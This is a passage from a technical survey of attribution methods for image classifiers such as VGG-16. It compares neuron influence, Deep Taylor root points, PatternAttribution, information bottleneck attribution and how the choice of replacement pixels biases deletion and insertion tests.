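| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of these networks wrongly assigned a picture to the class. The best selections by influence contained less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% could match the full network. Selections by average activation needed at least half of the neurons to match it, and at about 1% the networks recognised nothing.

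Leino and colleagues tried many selection sizes and kept the ones with the best recall, so the comparison with the full network favors the selected neurons. The comparison between influence and activation is fairer, since they report the best result for each. It is direct evidence that the most active neurons are often not the ones that support the answer. The evidence comes from the same network that APPLE uses, but from a dense layer far above those that APPLE examines.

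Influence uses no reference state for the neuron itself. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the activation, whatever the activation is now. Neurons A and B from the first section, whose activations are 0.2 and 1.9 above their averages, would have equal influence if their gradients were equal.

This brings back the problem of scale. Rescaling a neuron by c divides its gradient by c. If neuron A has an influence of 0.4 and neuron B has 0.3, rescaling A with c = 2 lowers its influence to 0.2, below B's.

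Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron computes y = −x and the network outputs y. If x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its influence is +1 because the output rises with y. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity and doesn't have to add up to the change in the output. Both positions are reasonable, since conductance is useful for finding what lowered the score on this picture and influence is useful for deciding how to adjust the neuron.

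Dhamdhere and colleagues tested only one version of internal influence, which averages the gradient over faded versions of a single picture. Its poorer results therefore don't show how well influence works with a distribution of real pictures.

### Root points from weights and activations

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that passes the class score down one layer at a time as credit, without a reference image. For each neuron, the method looks for a root point, a nearby set of input values at which the neuron's output just reaches zero. It then divides the neuron's credit among its inputs, giving each input its weight times its distance from the root point.

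A good root point removes what the neuron detected and changes little else. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this for a whole image with a photograph of a building in which only the building is blurred. Finding such a point for an entire network is slow and may fail, but finding one for a single neuron takes one line of algebra.

Many root points exist, because a neuron's output reaches zero along a whole line or plane of input values. The rules differ in the direction in which they move from the actual inputs to reach it. Two of them are:

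- The w²-rule moves in the direction of the neuron's weights, which leads to the nearest root point. Each input's share of the credit is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.
- The z⁺-rule reduces only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same percentage. Each input's share is its activation times its weight, divided by the sum of these products. Inputs with negative weights get nothing.

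Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), with inputs of (1, 4). Its output is 5.

| | w²-rule | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Root point | (−1, 3) | (0.17, 0.67) |
| Credit to x₁ | 4 | 1.67 |
| Credit to x₂ | 1 | 3.33 |

The two rules rank the inputs differently. If the inputs come from a ReLU, the w²-rule's root point is also impossible, because x₁ can't be −1. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend the w²-rule for inputs that can take any value and the z⁺-rule for neurons that follow a ReLU.

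Another reason to avoid the w²-rule inside the network is that its credits depend on how the activations are scaled. If we double x₁ and halve its weight, the neuron computes the same thing, but the w²-rule's credits change from 4 and 1 to 2.5 and 2.5. The z⁺-rule's credits stay the same because they depend on the product of activation and weight.

Each neuron that receives inputs has its own root point, which sets a reference value for each of those inputs. An input that feeds 256 neurons can therefore have up to 256 different reference values on the same picture, and its total credit is the sum of what those neurons pass down to it. DeepLIFT and ablation instead use a single value to represent "no information" in each neuron.

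The z⁺-rule ignores negative weights, so it can't credit a neuron for suppressing another one. Montavon and colleagues designed it this way because they want credits that are never negative, which amounts to assuming that the picture contains no evidence against the class. This assumption is false for encoded absences.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, criticise how the method chooses its roots and find no principle for selecting one rule over another. The range of possible input values rules out some choices but still leaves more than one. Later guidance for the method includes asking people which kind of explanation they understand best.

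Sixt and Landgraf object on mathematical grounds that the calculation holds only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the inputs. Within a linear region, the same neurons stay active and a ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum. Its gradient changes when a neuron switches on or off. They tested four rules on 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network. Under every rule, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another region. This shows that the rules don't guarantee valid roots, but because the network had random weights, it doesn't show how often they fail in a trained classifier.

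They also prove that choosing valid roots would not fix the method. If a root point stays fixed when the inputs change slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. If the root point moves with the inputs, the credit passed downwards also depends on how fast it moves. The theory doesn't limit this rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

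The z⁺-rule in particular has a further problem. Sixt and Landgraf recount earlier work showing that, for some rules, randomizing the last layer's weights barely changes the heatmap. These rules multiply the credit by a table of positive numbers at each layer, and the product quickly settles into one fixed pattern. The explanation then hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain, so a ranking of neurons in the lower layers could be nearly the same for "polar bear" and "snowplough".

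The z⁺-rule's arithmetic is still correct. The rule divides credit in a definite way, and it may be useful if it passes ablation tests. But the name "Taylor decomposition" is not a reason to trust it more than other rules. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the choice of root point and the handling of biases as the method's two main design choices.

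### Signal and distractor

A neuron's weights can be a poor guide to what it detects. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a neuron that has two inputs, s + d and d, where s is the signal the neuron should extract and d is a distractor, such as the overall brightness of the picture. With weights of (1, −1), the neuron outputs (s + d) − d = s, which is exactly the signal.

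The weights sum to zero, so ranking by weight sum would mark them as unimportant. The second input has as large a weight as the first, but it contains no signal, and its weight serves only to cancel the distractor. If the distractor had another form, the weights would have to change even if the signal stayed the same.

If s is 2 and d is 10, the inputs are (12, 10) and the output is 2. The table shows each input's share of the output under three references.

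| Reference | Values | Credit to the first input | Credit to the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 12 | −10 |
| Nearest root point (w²-rule) | (11, 11) | 1 | 1 |
| The distractor alone | (10, 10) | 2 | 0 |

The neuron outputs zero at all three references, and each pair of credits adds up to 2. Only the last reference gives all the credit to the input that contains the signal.

The z⁺-rule also gives 2 and 0 here, but only because the signal happens to be in the input with the positive weight. If the inputs are instead d and d − s, or (10, 8), the same weights still give an output of 2, but the signal is now in the second input. The z⁺-rule still gives all the credit to the first input, which contains only the distractor.

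PatternAttribution, the method that Kindermans and colleagues propose, estimates the distractor from data and uses it as the root point. It runs the network on many pictures and measures how each input x varies with the neuron's output y:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

This vector, the pattern, gives the change in each input that goes with a change of 1 in the output. If s and d vary independently, the pattern for inputs of (s + d, d) is (1, 0). The estimated signal is the pattern times the output, or (2, 0), and subtracting it from the inputs leaves the distractor, (10, 10). Each input's credit is its weight times its pattern value times the output. For inputs of (d, d − s), the pattern is (0, −1) and the credits are correctly 0 and 2. Rescaling an input doesn't affect its credit, because its pattern value is multiplied by the scaling factor and its weight is divided by it.

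A fixed average can give the wrong credits when the distractor changes. If s averages 0 and d averages 10, both inputs average 10, which happens to be the right reference for this picture. On a brighter picture with d at 14, the inputs are (16, 14), and measuring from the averages gives credits of 6 and −4. PatternAttribution still gives 2 and 0, because its reference moves with the distractor.

Whether the second input should get credit depends on what the explanation is for. Setting it to zero changes the output from 2 to 12, so the neuron relies on it. Ablation suits an engineer who wants to know what would break the network. But if the explanation is meant to show which neurons carried information about the bear, an input that contains only brightness should get no credit, even when its weight is large.

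The same distinction applies to the deconvnet that APPLE and input resampling use for tracing. On a linear neuron, the deconvnet reproduces the weights, which show how the neuron extracts the signal rather than what the signal looks like.

### Estimating the signal in VGG-16

A ReLU complicates the estimate, because a neuron only has to cancel the distractor on pictures where it is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore calculate one pattern for pictures where the value before the ReLU is positive and another for the rest, and PatternAttribution uses the first. They estimated the patterns for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training pictures, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation needs only one backward pass.

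To test the patterns, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal from a neuron's inputs and checked how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from what was left. With a good estimate, this prediction should fail. On 50,000 new pictures, the direction of the weights did reasonably well in the first layer but not much better than a random direction in the higher layers. The patterns did much better throughout. This supports the claim that large weights in VGG-16 often serve to cancel distractors, although the patterns had an advantage because the researchers had derived them from the same criterion.

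A second test used the whole network. They divided each picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced the squares, in order of credit, with their average colour, and measured how fast the class probability fell. The separate patterns for active and inactive neurons gave by far the fastest fall. But a better reference for each neuron doesn't guarantee a better explanation of the network. Although a single pattern for both cases had estimated the signal better than the weights did, it did worse in this test than the weights and worse than treating the whole input as signal.

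The pattern also depends on the pictures used to estimate it. If polar bears nearly always appear on snow, brightness and bear vary together, and the covariance can't fully separate them. If d tends to rise by 0.5 whenever s rises by 1, the pattern in the original example becomes (1.5, 0.5). The credits then change from 2 and 0 to 3 and −1, even though the neuron's weights and its output on the photograph stay the same.

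## How does an information bottleneck use activation statistics as its reference?

Ablation to the mean replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many pictures, but it ignores how much the activation normally varies. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), the method in *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), accounts for this variation. It replaces activations with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the neuron's activations over a dataset, where a neuron is a single position in a feature map. IBA then searches for the most noise a layer can take while the network still recognises the class. Activations that the search leaves mostly intact count as important.

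### Mixing activations with noise

IBA replaces each activation r in one chosen layer with the mixture

k·r + (1 − k)·ε

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The kept share k lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every neuron. Suppose a neuron averages 2 and outputs 8 on the picture. If k is 0.5 and the random draw is 3, the next layer receives 5.5. If k is 1 it receives 8, and if k is 0 it receives only noise.

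*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), which applies IBA to language models, explains that the noise has the neuron's own mean and variance so that the input to the next layer keeps its usual magnitude even when noise replaces all the activations.

The match is only approximate. With k fixed at 0.5, the mixture has half the neuron's usual variance, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures generally don't keep the original mean and variance. The noise is also independent at every position, whereas neighbouring activations tend to vary together. If nine neighbouring neurons always move together with a standard deviation of 1, their average also has a standard deviation of 1. The average of nine independent noise values, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the output of a filter that averages them varies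 less than usual.

### Searching for the most noise

For one picture and one class, the search looks for the kept shares that minimise

−ln p + β × information

where p is the probability of the class with the noise in place. The second term adds up the information that every neuron still passes on, and the weight β sets how much that information costs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Every k starts at about 0.993, so at first the network behaves almost normally. The program makes ten copies of the picture, adds different noise to each and uses gradients to adjust the kept shares. It does this ten times, so the network runs 100 times in total. It also blurs the grid of kept shares, because pooling ignores some positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the result.

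Schulz and colleagues apply the noise at layer 8 of VGG-16, one of the layers Konam examined. The layer has 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 activations, each with its own k. To make a heatmap, they sum the scores of all 512 channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid. Summing each channel's scores over its positions would instead rank the channels, as APPLE does, but Schulz and colleagues tested only the heatmaps.

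*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that every heatmap requires its own optimisation. Schulz and colleagues offer a faster version, the readout bottleneck, in which a second network learns to predict the kept shares. They recommend the slower version because it did better in their tests.

### The score of one activation

A neuron's score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the mixture for this picture is from the reference distribution. The reference is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is what the next layer would receive if the neuron passed on nothing.

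For a given activation r, the mixture is normal with mean kr + (1 − k)μ and standard deviation (1 − k)σ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give the formula for the divergence between two normal distributions:

ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

Let z = (r − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean. The means of the two distributions then differ by kzσ. When we substitute this into the formula, σ cancels and the score is

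−ln(1 − k) + ((1 − k)² + k²z² − 1)/2

The result is in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 gives bits. The table shows some values in bits.

| Kept share k | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |

An activation exactly at its mean still scores 0.46 bits when k is 0.5, because the next layer receives information that the neuron is near its average on this image, which rules out the more extreme values it sometimes takes. A method that measures only the difference from the mean would give this neuron a score of zero.

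The score also depends on z², so an activation far below its mean counts as much as one equally far above. IBA can therefore give credit to a neuron that a feature has suppressed, as in an encoded absence. But the score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the activation was above or below its mean.

A large z increases the penalty for keeping a neuron, and the search will set k close to zero unless the class probability depends on that neuron. A large z alone therefore doesn't make a neuron important.

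### Zero instead of the mean

The two neurons from the first section show what the mean contributes. Neuron A has an activation of 5.0 and a mean of 4.8, and neuron B has an activation of 2.0 and a mean of 0.1. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and a kept share of 0.5.

| | z from the mean | Score in bits | z from zero | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.2 | 0.47 | 5.0 | 4.97 |
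| Neuron B | 1.9 | 1.11 | 2.0 | 1.18 |

B scores higher than A when the noise is centred on each neuron's mean, but A scores over four times as high as B when the noise is centred on zero.

The kept shares would change too. Noise centred on 4.8 barely disturbs the layers that depend on A, so the search can usually remove A's signal without harm. If the noise is centred on zero instead, it removes the constant amount those layers depend on, and the search may have to keep A's signal. A neuron that is active on every picture could then brighten large parts of the heatmap.

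Rescaling a neuron changed APPLE's rankings, but it doesn't change the solution to this search. Rescaling multiplies r, μ and σ by the same factor, so z stays the same, and the class probability for any given k doesn't change either.

### Why the total is an upper bound

The quantity that IBA tries to limit is the mutual information between the original activations and the mixtures, i.e. how much the mixtures reveal about the originals. Calculating it exactly requires the distribution of the mixtures over all possible pictures, which nobody knows. Schulz and colleagues use the normal reference in its place and treat all the neurons as independent. They show that

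mutual information = average score − KL(true distribution of the mixtures, reference)

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the average score is at least as large as the mutual information.

The gap exists even for a single neuron whose activations are exactly normally distributed. If k is always 0.5, the average score is 0.64 bits but the mutual information is 0.5 bits. Redundancy between neurons widens the gap. If two neurons always have the same activation, their scores add up to 1.28 bits, but the two mixtures together contain only 0.79 bits of information about the original activations.

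The bound holds for any activation distribution, but it is looser when the activations aren't normal. The noise is also less realistic in that case. A neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of pictures and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so about 37% of the noise values are negative, which is impossible after a ReLU. Schulz and colleagues defend the assumption of normality by pointing out that activations directly after a convolution, before any ReLU, tend to be normal.

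The upper bound guarantees that if a region scores zero, the network can recognise the class without any information from it. This guarantee doesn't quite extend to small scores. A position where all 512 channels have a k of 0.1 passes on at least 7 bits by this measure, although each channel contributes almost nothing.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the guarantee, the original network may still have used the region when no noise was added.

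A high score doesn't prove that a region was necessary either. If a photograph shows two polar bears and one alone is enough for the answer, the search may keep the left bear and replace the right one with noise. The left bear then scores highly, although removing it from the photograph would leave the answer unchanged. Which bear is kept could depend on the random noise, and Schulz and colleagues report that heatmaps vary slightly between runs even for single objects.

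### How well did it do in tests?

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the degradation test, they replaced square tiles of an image with a constant value, first from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order. With a good heatmap, the class probability falls quickly when the most relevant tiles go first and slowly when they go last. The score is the area between the two probability curves, and a random heatmap scores zero.

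The bounding-box test measures how many of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box drawn around the object. It was run on 11,849 images in which the box covered less than a third of the image. The table gives IBA's results at the value of β that was best overall.

| Test | IBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, degradation, 8-pixel tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 14-pixel tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 |
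| VGG-16, bounding box | 0.593 | 0.441 |
| ResNet-50, degradation, 8-pixel tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| ResNet-50, degradation, 14-pixel tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50, bounding box | 0.620 | 0.468 |

IBA came first in five of the six settings. Its narrow leads in the degradation tests are weak evidence, because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's hyperparameters by their degradation score but used the original authors' hyperparameters for the other methods. Its bounding-box leads are much larger, but that test measures whether a heatmap highlights the object, which isn't always what the network relied on.

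PatternAttribution, which also estimates its reference from data, scored 0.440 on VGG-16 with 8-pixel tiles. Its estimated distractor did clearly worse than matched noise in this test.

IBA also passed the randomisation check that the z⁺-rule fails. When Schulz and colleagues randomised the last dense layer, the similarity between the old and new heatmaps fell by about 0.4.

### The effect of β

Schulz and colleagues set β relative to n, the number of activations in the layer. With β = 10/n, the second term of the loss is ten times the average information per activation. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, whose top-1 accuracy without the bottleneck was 76.0%.

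| β | Information per activation | Accuracy with the bottleneck, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/n | 3.174 | 100.0 |
| 0.1/n | 0.525 | 96.3 |
| 1/n | 0.248 | 100.0 |
| 10/n | 0.098 | 98.4 |
| 100/n | 0.019 | 42.7 |

When β is 1000/n or higher, the search removes everything and the heatmap is blank. Between β = 0.1/n and 1/n, the heatmaps look similar, but the amount of information halves. A score of 2 bits therefore can't be interpreted without knowing β.

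The accuracy rises above 76% because the search is given the correct class and can remove evidence for other classes. The heatmap shows which activations are enough for the class, which may differ from those that produced the original answer. To explain a mistake, the user would have to run the search for the class the network chose.

The totals also show how loose the bound can be. At 10/n, the average of 0.098 over about 400,000 activations adds up to tens of thousands of bits, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. Some of the excess is information about the object's position and appearance, but the total also includes redundant information counted many times.

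The scale is uncertain by a factor of two. Schulz and colleagues report 2.5 per activation at the start of the search, where the formula gives 5.0 nats, and they don't explain the difference. A constant factor would not change the order of the regions if the kept shares stay the same.

### The effect of the layer

An earlier layer has a finer grid, so its heatmap is less blurry when enlarged, but its bound on the information is looser. As Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck in VGG-16 from layer 8 to layer 1, the scores for a picture of a broom spread evenly over the picture and the broom disappeared from the heatmap. They attribute this to the normal reference, which overestimates the information more in early layers and so leads the search to remove too much of it.

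InputIBA runs the search in a deep layer, then looks for a mask on the input image that has the same effect in that layer. It raised a score for how well the heatmap fits the object's bounding box from 0.356 to 0.476, and took 24 seconds per image.

In *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025) applied IBA to two detectors of faked videos and chose the layer by eye. Earlier layers gave sharp heatmaps that picked out edges and textures, while some later ones gave diffuse heatmaps. Choosing the clearest heatmap can't establish which layer gives the most accurate one.

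### Which pictures supply the mean and the variance?

The pictures used to estimate μ and σ are part of the reference. Suppose a neuron that responds to snow has an activation of 6 on a photograph of a polar bear. If μ and σ are estimated from all kinds of pictures, both might be 2, which gives a z of 2 and, with k at 0.5, a score of 1.18 bits. Estimating them from snowy scenes only might give a μ of 5 and a σ of 1, which would lower z to 1 and the score to 0.64 bits.

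The search might not even keep the neuron open in the second case, because noise centred on 5 would still indicate snow to the later layers. Switching from the first reference to the second changes what the photograph is compared with, from pictures in general to other snowy scenes.

The number of pictures matters most for neurons that are rarely active. A neuron that responds to 1% of pictures has about a 60% chance of being inactive on all 50 pictures in a random sample. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero and z is undefined or infinite, so the program needs a minimum σ, which would determine the score. For a neuron with normally distributed activations, an estimate of σ from 50 pictures would typically be off by about 10%. If the estimate is 10% too low, a score of 2.08 bits becomes about 2.5.

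No study appears to have tested how the heatmap changes with the images used to estimate the two statistics. Schulz and colleagues tried different layers, values of β, learning rates, numbers of steps and amounts of blurring, but did not report comparing datasets or sample sizes for these estimates. Two medical applications, *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) and *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023), describe estimating the statistics from a batch of samples. The choice of batch could matter in such work, since healthy patients and sick ones would give different references.

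### Versions for images with captions

Later versions of IBA explain models such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) replaces the class probability with this score, so the method needs no labels. It also drops the activation statistics. The noise has mean 0 and a single standard deviation, chosen by the user, for the whole layer, and the reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

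This brings back the problems that matched noise avoids. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the activation itself replaces z in the formula. In a ReLU layer, rescaling a neuron from 2 to 4 would then raise its score from 1.18 to 3.34 bits at k = 0.5. Keeping a neuron that is always strongly active would add a large information penalty, and removing it would be harmful. Wang and colleagues report that the heatmaps are sensitive to the noise level, β and the layer, and suggest choosing these with a test that retrains the model on damaged data.

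In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that random noise makes results differ between runs, that β has a large influence and that scores can't be negative. They shrink the noise to zero and multiply the whole layer by one number that rises from 0 to 1. A neuron's score is the total effect of the resulting change in its own activation on the match with the caption. This removes the randomness and β, and allows negative scores, but the reference is now a layer of zeros. The procedure is essentially integrated gradients from zero, which NeurFlow also uses.

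*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review, describes the scores as adding up exactly to the mutual information lost. But Zhu and colleagues use the similarity between picture and caption in place of mutual information, so their scores are not in bits. The choice of layer also affects the results. On ImageNet, keeping only the highlighted parts of a picture reduced the match least with layer 3, while layer 9 was far better for captions.

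In a later version, *TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026), a small network predicts one noise level for each pair of a picture and its caption. The method addresses pairs in which the caption doesn't fit the picture, where earlier methods still highlight something. A high noise level also reduces the pressure to match the caption. On pictures with deliberately altered captions, the overlap between the heatmap and the correct object was 11.8%, compared with 8.7% for the method of Wang and colleagues. With correct captions, the overlap was 16.3% and 14.2%, respectively.

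Huang and colleagues also tested other noise levels, measuring how often the match improved when the model received only the highlighted parts. For correct captions, the share of cases that improved fell by 4.2 percentage points with a fixed level and by 3.6 with a random one. For altered captions, reversing the learned levels lowered it by 8.4 points. The level matters, but it affects both the noise and the loss, so these tests can't show how much of the difference comes from the reference.

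The predicted level describes how reliable a pair is. Every neuron in the layer shares it, so it can't correct for the different means and scales of individual neurons the way μ and σ do in the original method. Huang and colleagues also warn that a picture-dependent noise level may reveal information about the picture, which weakens the theoretical guarantees.

### Training the network with bottlenecks

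All these methods add noise to a network that was trained without it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, argues that this raises doubts about whether the explanation is faithful, and builds the bottlenecks into the network from the start. The network is a small vision transformer with 36 attention heads. Each head sends its output through its own noisy channel, and training penalises the information it sends.

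The reference for every channel is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The heads learn to produce this distribution when they have no information to send, whereas in an existing network the choice would be arbitrary. Training with dropout gives zero a similar meaning.

On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy ranged from 69.2% with no communication between patches to 78.2% for an ordinary transformer. Allowing about one nat of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two points, and allowing one nat per patch added about two more. With the strongest penalty Murphy analyses in detail, only one head remained active, and it seemed to respond to patches repeated elsewhere in the picture. Murphy tested this by pasting 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into pictures, and the head's message shifted further each time. All three training runs produced an active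 head that appeared to respond to repetition.

This directly measures information flow between parts of a picture, which APPLE and input resampling don't do. However, each level of the penalty requires training a separate network for 1,000 epochs. Even with no penalty, the network with bottlenecks scored up to about a point lower than the ordinary one. The method suits an engineer designing a new classifier, but it can't explain the answers of a drone's existing one.

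## How much do the results change when the replacement pixels change?

Konam and colleagues proposed but didn't run an automatic check for APPLE. A program would block out the important patches and measure whether their importance correlates with the change in the class score. VGG-16 always takes 224 by 224 pixels, so blocking out a patch means replacing its pixels with other colours, which are a reference state for pixels.

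Suppose an image shows a polar bear on snow, and APPLE ranks a patch showing the bear's black nose above a patch of white fur. Painting the nose patch black might lower the class score by only 0.5, because it was nearly black already, while painting the fur patch black might lower it by 4. With white paint, the drops might be 4 for the nose and 0.5 for the fur. The check would then support APPLE's ranking with white paint and contradict it with black. Setting the pixels to zero makes them black only if the program does it before subtracting the average training colour.

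### Deletion and insertion

Researchers use two standard versions of this check to test heatmaps. The deletion test replaces pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, until none of the picture remains. It records the class score after each step and adds up the scores. A low total is good because it means the score fell quickly. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls this procedure pixel-flipping.

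The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the most important pixels first. Here a high total is good because it means the network needed only a few pixels to recognise the object. The degradation test that Schulz and colleagues used for IBA is similar but uses square tiles.

Such tests are supposed to determine which explanation to trust when methods disagree, as they often do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

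Researchers had discussed the choice of reference image before 2020, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared many options and is a common starting point for later work. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified pictures by integrated gradients, using a different reference image each time. It then removed the top pixels by blurring them or replacing them with an average value. Explanations that used random noise or training pictures as references did better than most others. But when the test removed pixels by blurring, a blurred reference did equally well. The article raises the question of whether a noise reference would likewise gain from a test that fills pixels with noise, and it names no best reference.

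### Eleven ways to replace a pixel

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested this dependence on a larger scale. It applied more than 15 heatmap methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ran the deletion test on over 2,000 pictures with 11 replacement schemes.

| Type of replacement | Schemes |
|---|---|
| A single colour | Zero, a random colour, the dataset's average colour, the dataset's median colour, the picture's own average colour |
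| Noise | Uniform, normal |
| Shuffled pixels | From the whole picture, from the surrounding area |
| Altered wave patterns | Shuffled strengths, shuffled positions |

The last two schemes treat the picture as a sum of wave patterns and shuffle either how strong the waves are or where their peaks lie.

The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed greatly between replacement schemes. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable scheme. Picard and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a vision transformer with nine schemes.

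The insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50 and somewhat less stable on the transformer. However, Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading, because about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images. They measure whether an image is out-of-distribution by the distance between its representation inside the network and that of the nearest training image. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it rewards methods that quickly turn a strange image into a more normal one. About 80% of the deletion score comes from in-distribution images.

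The difference comes partly from how the tests add up their scores. Suppose the class probability in a deletion test is 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 after the first five of ten steps, and zero after that. The first two steps, when most of the picture is still intact, contribute 1.4 of the total of 1.75, or 80%. In an insertion test, the probability may rise early and stay high, so many steps with a half-restored picture contribute to the total.

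A strange image makes an insertion ranking hard to interpret, though not necessarily wrong, because the score mixes the effect of the missing information with the effect of the strangeness on the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about deletion. It compared heatmaps with a random order of pixels, using both zeros and noise as replacements, and found that the score falls both because information is lost and because isolated pixels look unnatural.

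### A network with two pixels

Picard and colleagues show that the results depend on the replacement scheme even in a linear network, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels.

A network that computes the score 2x₁ + x₂ gives a picture with the pixels (1, 3) a score of 5. The plain gradient for each pixel is its weight, so the values are 2 and 1, and pixel 1 ranks first. Gradient times input gives 2 and 3, so pixel 2 ranks first.

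If the deletion test sets pixels to zero, removing pixel 2 first gives scores of 2 and 0, for a total of 2, while removing pixel 1 first gives 3 and 0, for a total of 3. Gradient times input ranks pixel 2 first, so it gets the lower, better total. In general, setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by the pixel's value times its weight, so removing the pixels with the largest products first gives the lowest total. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients from zero and two methods that mask parts of the picture also give this order in a linear network.

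If the test instead adds random noise to each pixel, the change in the score no longer depends on the pixel's own value. The average change is the average noise times the weight. The table gives the average totals for three versions of the test.

| Change to each pixel | Pixel 2 first (gradient times input) | Pixel 1 first (plain gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 2 | 3 |
| Add uniform noise between 0 and 1 | 12 | 12.5 |
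| Add uniform noise between −1 and 0 | 8 | 7.5 |

Picard and colleagues conclude that noise between 0 and 1 favours the plain gradient, but their proof has a sign error. This noise raises the pixels by 0.5 on average, so changing the pixel with the largest weight first raises the score fastest and gives the worst total. The plain gradient gives the best total if the noise lowers the pixels, as in the last row. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same average total. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on how the test changes the pixels.

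The same arithmetic may explain why the blurred reference did well when the test blurred pixels. In a linear network, replacing a pixel x with a value r lowers the score by (x − r) times the pixel's weight. Integrated gradients assigns the pixel this same importance when its reference value is r. In this case, the deletion test favours the explanation whose reference matches the test's replacement pixels, and a good result shows only that the two match. A weaker version of this effect probably remains in deep networks, which are not linear.

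### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues say replacement pixels should remove as much information as possible, which they measure by how far the network's class scores fall, while keeping the picture close to the training data. None of the existing schemes did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced pictures less like the training data.

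A replacement that looks empty to a person can also raise the network's score for a class. When Picard and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on images made entirely of replacement pixels, it assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. If an image of pure noise gets a high score for some class, filling a patch with noise removes the original content and also adds evidence for that class.

They therefore generate a reference image for each network, optimising it to bring the outputs of the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. If these outputs reach zero, the class scores depend only on the last layer's biases. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strengths of its wave patterns (the Fourier amplitudes) at the dataset average and change only their positions (the phases). The resulting images differed widely among nine networks, which supports the view that no single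 colour or pattern is a neutral input for all of them.

This reference image removed information more efficiently than the existing schemes while staying closer to the training data. But it has limitations:

- The optimisation may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- Making the second-to-last layer output zero is itself a choice of reference state for neurons. The problems with zero in earlier sections could return here, for example if a silent neuron is evidence that some feature is absent.
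- The procedure optimises the whole image. A square cut from it and pasted into a photograph of a polar bear won't necessarily have no effect on the network.

### Filling the gap with a realistic scene

Inpainting can also supply the replacement pixels. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting algorithm in deletion tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to avoid visible artefacts. More powerful generative models can produce quite realistic pictures, which should reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

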